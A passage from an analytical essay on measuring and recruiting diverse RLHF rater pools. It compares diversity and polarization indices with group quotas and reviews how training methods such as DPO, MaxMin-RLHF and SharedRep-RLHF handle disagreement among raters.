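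The fix is to calculate a separate C for each topic and publish the average with the weights used. Each similarity is then estimated from less data, since dividing Community Alignment's 2,582 shared prompts among 20 topics would leave about 129 for each. If the topics' scores differ by no more than sampling error would produce, the average is a better estimate for each topic than its own score. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each topic's score towards the average, most strongly for topics with few prompts.

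### Differences that only combined groups reveal

Comparing raters by gender and ethnicity separately can miss differences that depend on both. Suppose men of ethnicity A and women of ethnicity B call 30% of responses unsafe, while women of A and men of B call 60% unsafe. If the four groups are equal in size, each gender and each ethnicity averages 45%, so the distance between genders is zero, as is the distance between ethnicities. Yet half of all random pairs of raters come from groups that are 30 points apart. The between-group share of disagreement is 9% when raters are grouped by both gender and ethnicity, but zero when they are grouped by only one.

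White raters in DICES-350 come close to this pattern, since the men agreed with each other unusually often and the women unusually rarely. In D3, women overall had a GAI of 1.02, which was not significant, but the GAI was 1.31 for North American women, 1.28 for Western European women and 0.66 for women in the Indian cultural sphere. Raters in the Sinosphere had a GAI of 1.00 overall, but it was 2.23 for those over 50 and 0.41 for those aged 30 to 50. The last two figures are ratios of very low agreement scores, so small changes in agreement would alter them a lot.

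Calculating similarities between combined groups would reveal such differences, but the groups quickly become too small. Two genders, five ethnicities and three age groups make 30 combinations. DICES-350 has only two White Millennials among its 104 raters, so Prabhakaran and colleagues did not test its combinations of age and ethnicity. Testing 30 combinations at the 5% level would also produce one or two false findings on average if no real differences existed.

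Balanced recruitment can solve part of the problem. The image dataset that Mishra and colleagues used has nearly equal numbers of raters for every combination of ethnicity, age group and gender. With less balanced data, an analyst can start from what gender and ethnicity predict separately and let a combined group depart from that prediction only as far as its sample size justifies. If the raters have all answered the same questions, the analyst can use the individual index G, which does not require choosing combinations.

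### One number captures the structure of disagreement

Fearon gives the example of a country with one group at 48% and many groups at 1% each. Its F is 0.76, almost the same as the 0.75 of a country with four equal groups, although the two countries' politics would probably be very different.

Training on two pools with the same C can also benefit their groups very differently. Suppose each group in a pool chooses between two responses independently, so any two groups agree half the time. Two random raters then disagree equally often in both pools, with C about 0.38. If the developer trains a model on the majority's choice, the group with 48% gets its preferred response practically every time, because it needs only a few of the small groups to agree with it. Each small group gets its preferred response half the time. In the pool with four equal groups, every group gets its preferred response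 69% of the time, counting ties as half.

Polarization indices respond to this kind of concentration. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed the best-known one in 1994, on the theory that people feel more antagonism towards others when the others are further away and when more people share their own position. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, write a person's antagonism towards someone at distance d as π^α × f(d), where π is the size of the person's own group and f rises with distance. Adding this up over all pairs, with population shares for group sizes and f(d) equal to d, gives

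P = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ^(1 + α) pⱼ dᵢⱼ

With α at 0 and d equal to 1 − r, P is simply C. A positive α gives extra weight to large groups. The table uses α = 1 and treats every pair of groups as wholly dissimilar:

| Pool | F | P |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equal groups | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| One group at 48%, 52 groups at 1% | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Four equal groups | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Two equal groups | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The two indices rank these pools in opposite orders. F rises as a population splits into more groups, while P is highest when the population forms two groups of equal size.

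Under one of Esteban and Ray's axioms, if two small groups hold similar positions far from a large group, merging them at their midpoint must increase polarization. Suppose half of a pool is at 0 on a scale of values, a quarter at 0.8 and a quarter at 1. When the two smaller groups both move to 0.9, the average distance between two random raters falls from 0.475 to 0.45, but P rises from 0.175 to 0.225 because the raters now form two clear sides.

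The theory of antagonism fits raters poorly, but P is still useful because a large bloc of people who choose alike has a strong effect on a reward model. However, P requires choices as debatable as those used for C. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol argue that Esteban and Ray allowed too narrow a family of indices because they treated people as infinitely divisible, and that this family ranks some societies in the wrong order. They also show that one axiom requires each further unit of distance to add at least as much antagonism as the last. This seems wrong for raters, since two people can at most disagree about every choice. Dropping the axiom, as their paper allows, permits an f that levels off.

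P also depends on how the analyst labels groups. If an analyst splits one of two equal groups into identical halves, P falls from 0.25 to 0.19, although nobody's values have changed. Esteban and Ray's model avoids this by defining a group as everyone who holds the same position, but people with different demographic labels can hold the same position. Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004), in *Polarization*, developed a version for continuous income distributions, with methods for estimating it from samples and testing whether differences are due to chance. *The measurement of social polarization in a multi-group context* extends that version beyond income, which is closer to what a measure of values would need.

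Replacing C with P would exchange one incomplete summary for another. In Esteban and Ray's *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization*, the level of conflict depends jointly on fractionalization, polarization and the Gini coefficient of inequality. P also doesn't show whether any group has a majority. When all groups are wholly dissimilar, a pool with three equal groups and a pool with groups of 55%, 30% and 15% both have a P of 0.22, but the largest group in the second pool can win every vote on its own.

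Fearon dealt with this by plotting the share of each country's second-largest group against the share of its largest. A developer could publish the same two shares for a rater pool, along with the full table of similarities. For a model trained on majority choices, counting how often each group's preferred response wins would be even more informative.

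## Should raters be chosen by such an index or by group quotas?

An index that describes a pool of raters well can still be a poor guide to recruiting one. When an analyst calculates C for an existing pool, the groups' shares are fixed, and C estimates how likely two of its members are to disagree. A developer who recruits to raise C chooses those shares, and the pool with the highest C can have a very odd mix of groups. Eguchi makes the same distinction in ecology, between a community's actual composition and the most diverse composition its habitat would allow.

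### The pool with the highest score

Put three groups of raters at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a scale of values, and let their dissimilarity be the distance between them. An earlier example used the same three groups. If the middle group has share m and the outer groups divide the rest equally,

C = (1 − m²)/2

C is 0.44 when the three groups are the same size, 0.495 when the middle group makes up 10% of raters, and highest, at 0.50, when the middle group is left out entirely, so a developer who chose raters to maximize C would hire nobody from the middle group.

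However many groups lie along the scale, C is highest when half the raters come from the lowest group and half from the highest. Two random raters lie on opposite sides of a gap between neighboring groups with probability 2P(1 − P), where P is the share of the pool below the gap. C is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the width of its gap. Each probability is highest when P is 1/2, and the half-and-half split makes P equal 1/2 at every gap. If a developer placed PRISM's 75 countries of birth on one axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map and maximized C, they would recruit from only two of them. With both axes and squared distances, two or three countries would be enough, all on the edge of the smallest circle that contains all 75.

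Ecologists have met the same problem with Rao's quadratic entropy. Pavoine and Bonsall (2009), in *Biological diversity*, show that several sets of shares can reach its maximum, even sets with no category in common, so there may be no single most diverse pool. Software can find these shares. The example in R Documentation's *divcmax* calculates them for 94 places in France, then picks out those with a share above zero.

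Pavoine and Bonsall also found that the outcome depends strongly on how distance is defined. If dissimilarity is the square root of the distance, the middle group in the example is 0.71 from each end instead of 0.5, and it gets 23% of the places in the best pool. With distances from a tree, such as Fearon's language tree, the best pool always includes every distinct language. So whether a group is hired at all can depend on a rule for converting distances that an analyst may have picked for convenience.

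In the three-group example, Leinster and Cobbold's diversity is highest without the middle group, even at low orders, which give more weight to rare viewpoints. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) proves that a single set of shares maximizes this diversity at every order. At order 0, the diversity is 2 without the middle group and 1.83 with equal thirds.

Small errors in the similarities can also have large effects on who gets hired. Eguchi gives an example with four types, two of them almost identical, one far away and one in the middle. When a weighted average of the shares is held constant, the most diverse composition gives 45% to the distant type, 55% to whichever of the two similar types lies very slightly further out, and nothing to the other two. Eguchi added tiny random errors to the positions 300 times. The 55% share went to one of the similar types 152 times and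 to the other 148 times, although the maximum score hardly changed. For a developer, the similar types might be two neighbouring countries, and a few survey answers could determine which one gets no places.

### Minimum shares and other repairs

The obvious fix is to set a minimum share for each group. A 20% floor for the middle group lowers the best C only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48. With squared distances, the same floor lowers the best score more, from 0.50 to 0.40.

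Eguchi's alternative subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference composition. The penalty is a chosen weight times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. With equal thirds as the reference and a weight of 0.1, the middle group gets 12.5% of the pool and C is 0.49. The penalty also makes the recommendation for the near-twins more stable. For tiny errors in opposite directions, the total difference between the two recommended compositions was 1.10 without the penalty and 0.10 with a weight of 0.02.

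Someone still has to choose the reference, which could be the model's users, the world's population or equal shares for every group, and the index provides no basis for preferring one of these. A minimum share for a group is also a quota. If a developer needs minimum shares because selection by the index would exclude some groups, the developer has to decide what purpose each group's inclusion serves.

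### When resemblance is a reason to hire fewer

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes diverse rater pools from representative ones. A diverse pool contains a wide range of relevant differences, while a representative pool roughly matches the population's make-up. Which kind matters depends on whether raters extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence or hold authority.

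Neither method suits raters who are hired to apply the designers' judgement. When OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, it tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. That makes sense if the aim is to copy the researchers' judgement at scale, but a higher score on an index of value diversity would then mean only that recruitment had been less successful.

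The case for discounting similar raters is strongest when raters supply evidence about facts, such as which outputs would hurt someone. Here Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position can often see harms that outsiders miss. Suppose 100 outputs in a batch are harmful, and Danish, Norwegian and Nigerian raters would each spot 40 of them. The Danes and Norwegians spot 36 in common, the Danes and Nigerians only 10. If the developer can afford raters from two countries, Danes and Norwegians will catch 44 harmful outputs, while Danes and Nigerians will catch 70. Both pools have a group count of 2 and an F of 0.50, so only the similarity between raters distinguishes them. A developer who ignored it could waste most of the second country's budget.

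The argument is strong, but it supports a narrower goal than maximizing C. A small religious minority may share its neighbours' views on almost everything and still be the first to recognize a slur against itself. An index based on similarity in general values would heavily discount that minority. The developer needs to measure similarity by the harms that groups notice, and to measure how many harms the pool covers rather than how often two raters disagree.

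Raters can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. The natural pool for this purpose mirrors the community, and maximizing C badly distorts the estimate. Suppose three groups make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the population, and the word offends nobody in the first, half of the second and everyone in the third. Overall, 30% of people find it offensive. The pool with the highest C draws half its raters from the first group and half from the third, which gives an estimate of 50%. Reweighting those two groups to their true sizes gives 17%, which is closer but still far too low because the pool leaves out the second group.

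### Why authority favours quotas

If raters decide questions on which reasonable people disagree, they act as a sort of miniature legislature. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 American election or refuse to answer. Raters have a claim to settle such questions only because they represent everyone else.

Suppose three countries have equal populations. Two of them have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the third. The pool with the highest C takes about a quarter of its raters from each of the similar countries and almost half from the third. Each citizen of the third country then counts for nearly twice as much as a citizen of either of the others, only because the other two countries are similar. If opinions in those two countries diverged, their citizens would gain places. Few people would accept this rule for allocating seats in a parliament,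 because resembling another group doesn't weaken a group's claim to be represented.

A defender of discounting could answer that a group loses little if its replacements vote the same way. That is a fair point about outcomes if they do so on every question, which is unlikely for the reasons already given about topics. The answer also leaves out authority, which on Coyne's account gives designers a reason because of who the raters are, whereas evidence gives them one because of what the raters say.

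Strictly, though, authority requires random and representative selection rather than quotas. Quotas can make the pool match the population on the characteristics they cover, but the volunteers who fill them may still be unusual in other ways, as the American raters in Community Alignment were in their politics. The best design would draw people at random within each quota. Quotas should also be proportional to population, because equal numbers from India and Iceland would give each Icelander thousands of times the influence of each Indian. Coyne mentions the view that small minorities should have some influence beyond their numbers, which would justify a modest minimum quota.

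Another advantage of proportional quotas is that the splitting argument, which seriously weakened the case for the group count and F, doesn't apply to them. If an official divides a group with 20% of the population into two halves, each half gets 10% of the places, so the total stays at 20%. People can gain places by inventing groups only when quotas give every group the same number of places.

### The practical case, and replies to it

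Quotas are easy to run. A recruitment firm can follow an instruction such as "three hundred people from each of these five countries", and an outsider can check the result by counting. A target for C needs a table of similarities, a rule for converting distances, weights for topics and a correction for small samples. A critic could dispute each of these, and a developer could adjust them to get a good score.

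With quotas, developers also don't have to ask applicants what they think about abortion, religion or homosexuality. People in some countries have good reason not to let a company record their answers. And if selection depended on those answers, applicants would soon learn which views were in demand and claim to hold them, so developers would end up selecting people who are good at guessing what they want to hear.

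The privacy advantage of quotas is limited. Age, gender and country are fairly harmless to record, but ethnicity and religion are sensitive too, and those are often the quotas that matter. A developer can also calculate C from national surveys without asking raters anything, but must then assume that raters resemble their compatriots. The more serious problem is that a pool can satisfy every quota and still lean heavily towards one set of values. Saakyan and colleagues found that demographics and cultural zone explain little of how raters differ.

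These replies don't justify using C as a target, but it can still be useful. A developer could set proportional quotas with modest floors, fill them, and then compute C or the individual index G to see whether the pool is narrower in its values than the quotas suggest. If money is left over for raters who will look for harms, similarity can help decide where to spend it. Coyne recommends separate annotation processes for different qualities, so there is no reason to recruit every pool by the same rule. Tone can follow the designers' taste, but medical claims need people with relevant knowledge, offensiveness needs a sample of the community, and political controversy needs people with authority.

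### What a single reward model does with disagreement

Careful recruitment achieves little if training discards the differences between raters. Coyne calls it self-defeating for developers to recruit people to capture many kinds of harm and then average out their judgements.

Standard methods do something close to this, though they don't take a simple average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assume people come in types, each with its own reward function. A single reward function can't reproduce the choices of such a mixture. They show that DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance that a random rater prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset.

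A ranking by Borda count depends on how often each response appears in the dataset as well as on the raters. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B. The Borda count is a response's average win rate against responses drawn from the dataset, with a response tying against itself. If the three responses are equally common, B wins with 0.63 to A's 0.57. If C makes up only 10% of the responses and A and B 45% each, A wins with 0.56 to B's 0.51, even though the raters and their diversity score are the same.

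Shirali and colleagues argue for maximizing the average reward across types. They also show that no amount of anonymous data reveals this average, because strong and mild preferences are recorded as the same choice. Pairs of judgements from the same person allow an approximate correction to DPO. If every type judges every comparison, one training objective can find the policy with the highest average reward, but it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. They prove that no objective that trains the policy directly, without a reward model, can use the other comparisons and still guarantee this result. Training a separate reward model for each type or person avoids this limit but takes more compute and storage. Dataset publishers could easily help by keeping a record of which rater made each judgement.

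### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits one reward model per group and then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. For the message about loss, if each group's reward is 1 for its preferred response and 0 for the other, the best policy gives the secular and the religious response half the time each, ignoring the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. This is true whether the religious group is 40% of the pool or 5%.

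So under this method a group's share of the pool no longer sets its influence, but it still determines how well the developer can learn what the group wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reran one of the original experiments and found that the minority needed about 20% of the data before its results came near the majority's. With fewer judgements, the minority's reward model is too inaccurate.

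SharedRep-RLHF learns a set of common traits from everyone's data, then learns how much weight each group puts on each trait. If the rewards are linear in known features of the text, the error bound shrinks with the size of the whole dataset rather than the group's share of it. A group with 100 of 10,000 comparisons could therefore gain a great deal. This is the only case where resemblance between groups clearly helps the smaller group, because what is learned about a common trait from the majority's choices also applies to the minority.

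Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority preferred short text and the minority preferred text that was both short and positive. For the mathematics problems, the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
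|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better for small minorities, but MaxMin-RLHF overtook it in mathematics when the minority made up 15% or 20% of the data. MaxMin-RLHF also did worse in mathematics when the minority's share was 5% than when it was 1%, which suggests that chance in training affects the results more than the narrow reported margins of error imply. The groups were formulas for scoring text rather than people, and each had a single preference shared by all its members, whereas people in real groups differ in their preferences.

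Shirali and colleagues raise a deeper objection to helping the worst-off group. We can infer only differences in reward from choices between responses. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's model leaves all its predicted choices the same, but it can change which group counts as worst off, and so which response the language model learns to give. The developer could remove this ambiguity by setting each group's average reward under the original language model to zero and comparing gains from there, but someone would have to justify that convention.

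Gordon and colleagues' jury learning, which Coyne cites as an example of the authority model, instead predicts each rater's judgement individually and lets the developer choose which people or groups should decide, and in what proportions. Recruitment then only has to supply enough people of each kind. People can still disagree about quotas, but they would be disagreeing about the jury, whose make-up is at least explicit, rather than about the pool of raters.

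### Training on one group's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested with real raters how much the choice of rater group changes a model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each judged five responses to prompts about gender. They rated each response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in all. Raters disagreed about 85% of the responses.

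Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservative raters rated emotional awareness 27% higher than liberal raters did, and Black raters rated it 44% higher than White raters did. These percentages probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than differences in average score, because they come from a regression that models odds.

The researchers then trained seven open models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and the choice of raters had a modest effect on the models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, and 0.046 higher after training on ratings from White rather than Black raters.

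Several technical choices mattered more. These are the differences in toxicity score:

| Comparison | Lower toxicity by |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of the majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 0.139 |
| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

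Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that keeping it makes models safer. Their comparison with unanimous ratings is weak evidence for this, because requiring unanimity left only about 15% of the responses to train on. The comparison with majority voting is more informative. Majority voting and averaging both reduce the data to one rating per response, but averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating (0.229 against 0.242 below the untrained models). Unless majority voting discarded many responses that had no majority, its worse result seems to come from ignoring how the minority voted.

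But lower toxicity doesn't mean a model matches its raters more closely. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, scored the outputs and had 85% agreement with human experts. If the men in the sample do object to less, a model that reflected them accurately should score as more toxic by someone else's standard. The results therefore don't show that women's or White raters' judgements are better, or that keeping disagreement makes a model more representative.

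The experiment also compared one group's ratings with another's, but did not compare a mixed pool with a uniform one. Testing whether a pool's diversity persists through training would require training one model on ratings from a pool with a high C and another on ratings from an equally large pool with a low C, then having new raters from every group judge each model's outputs.
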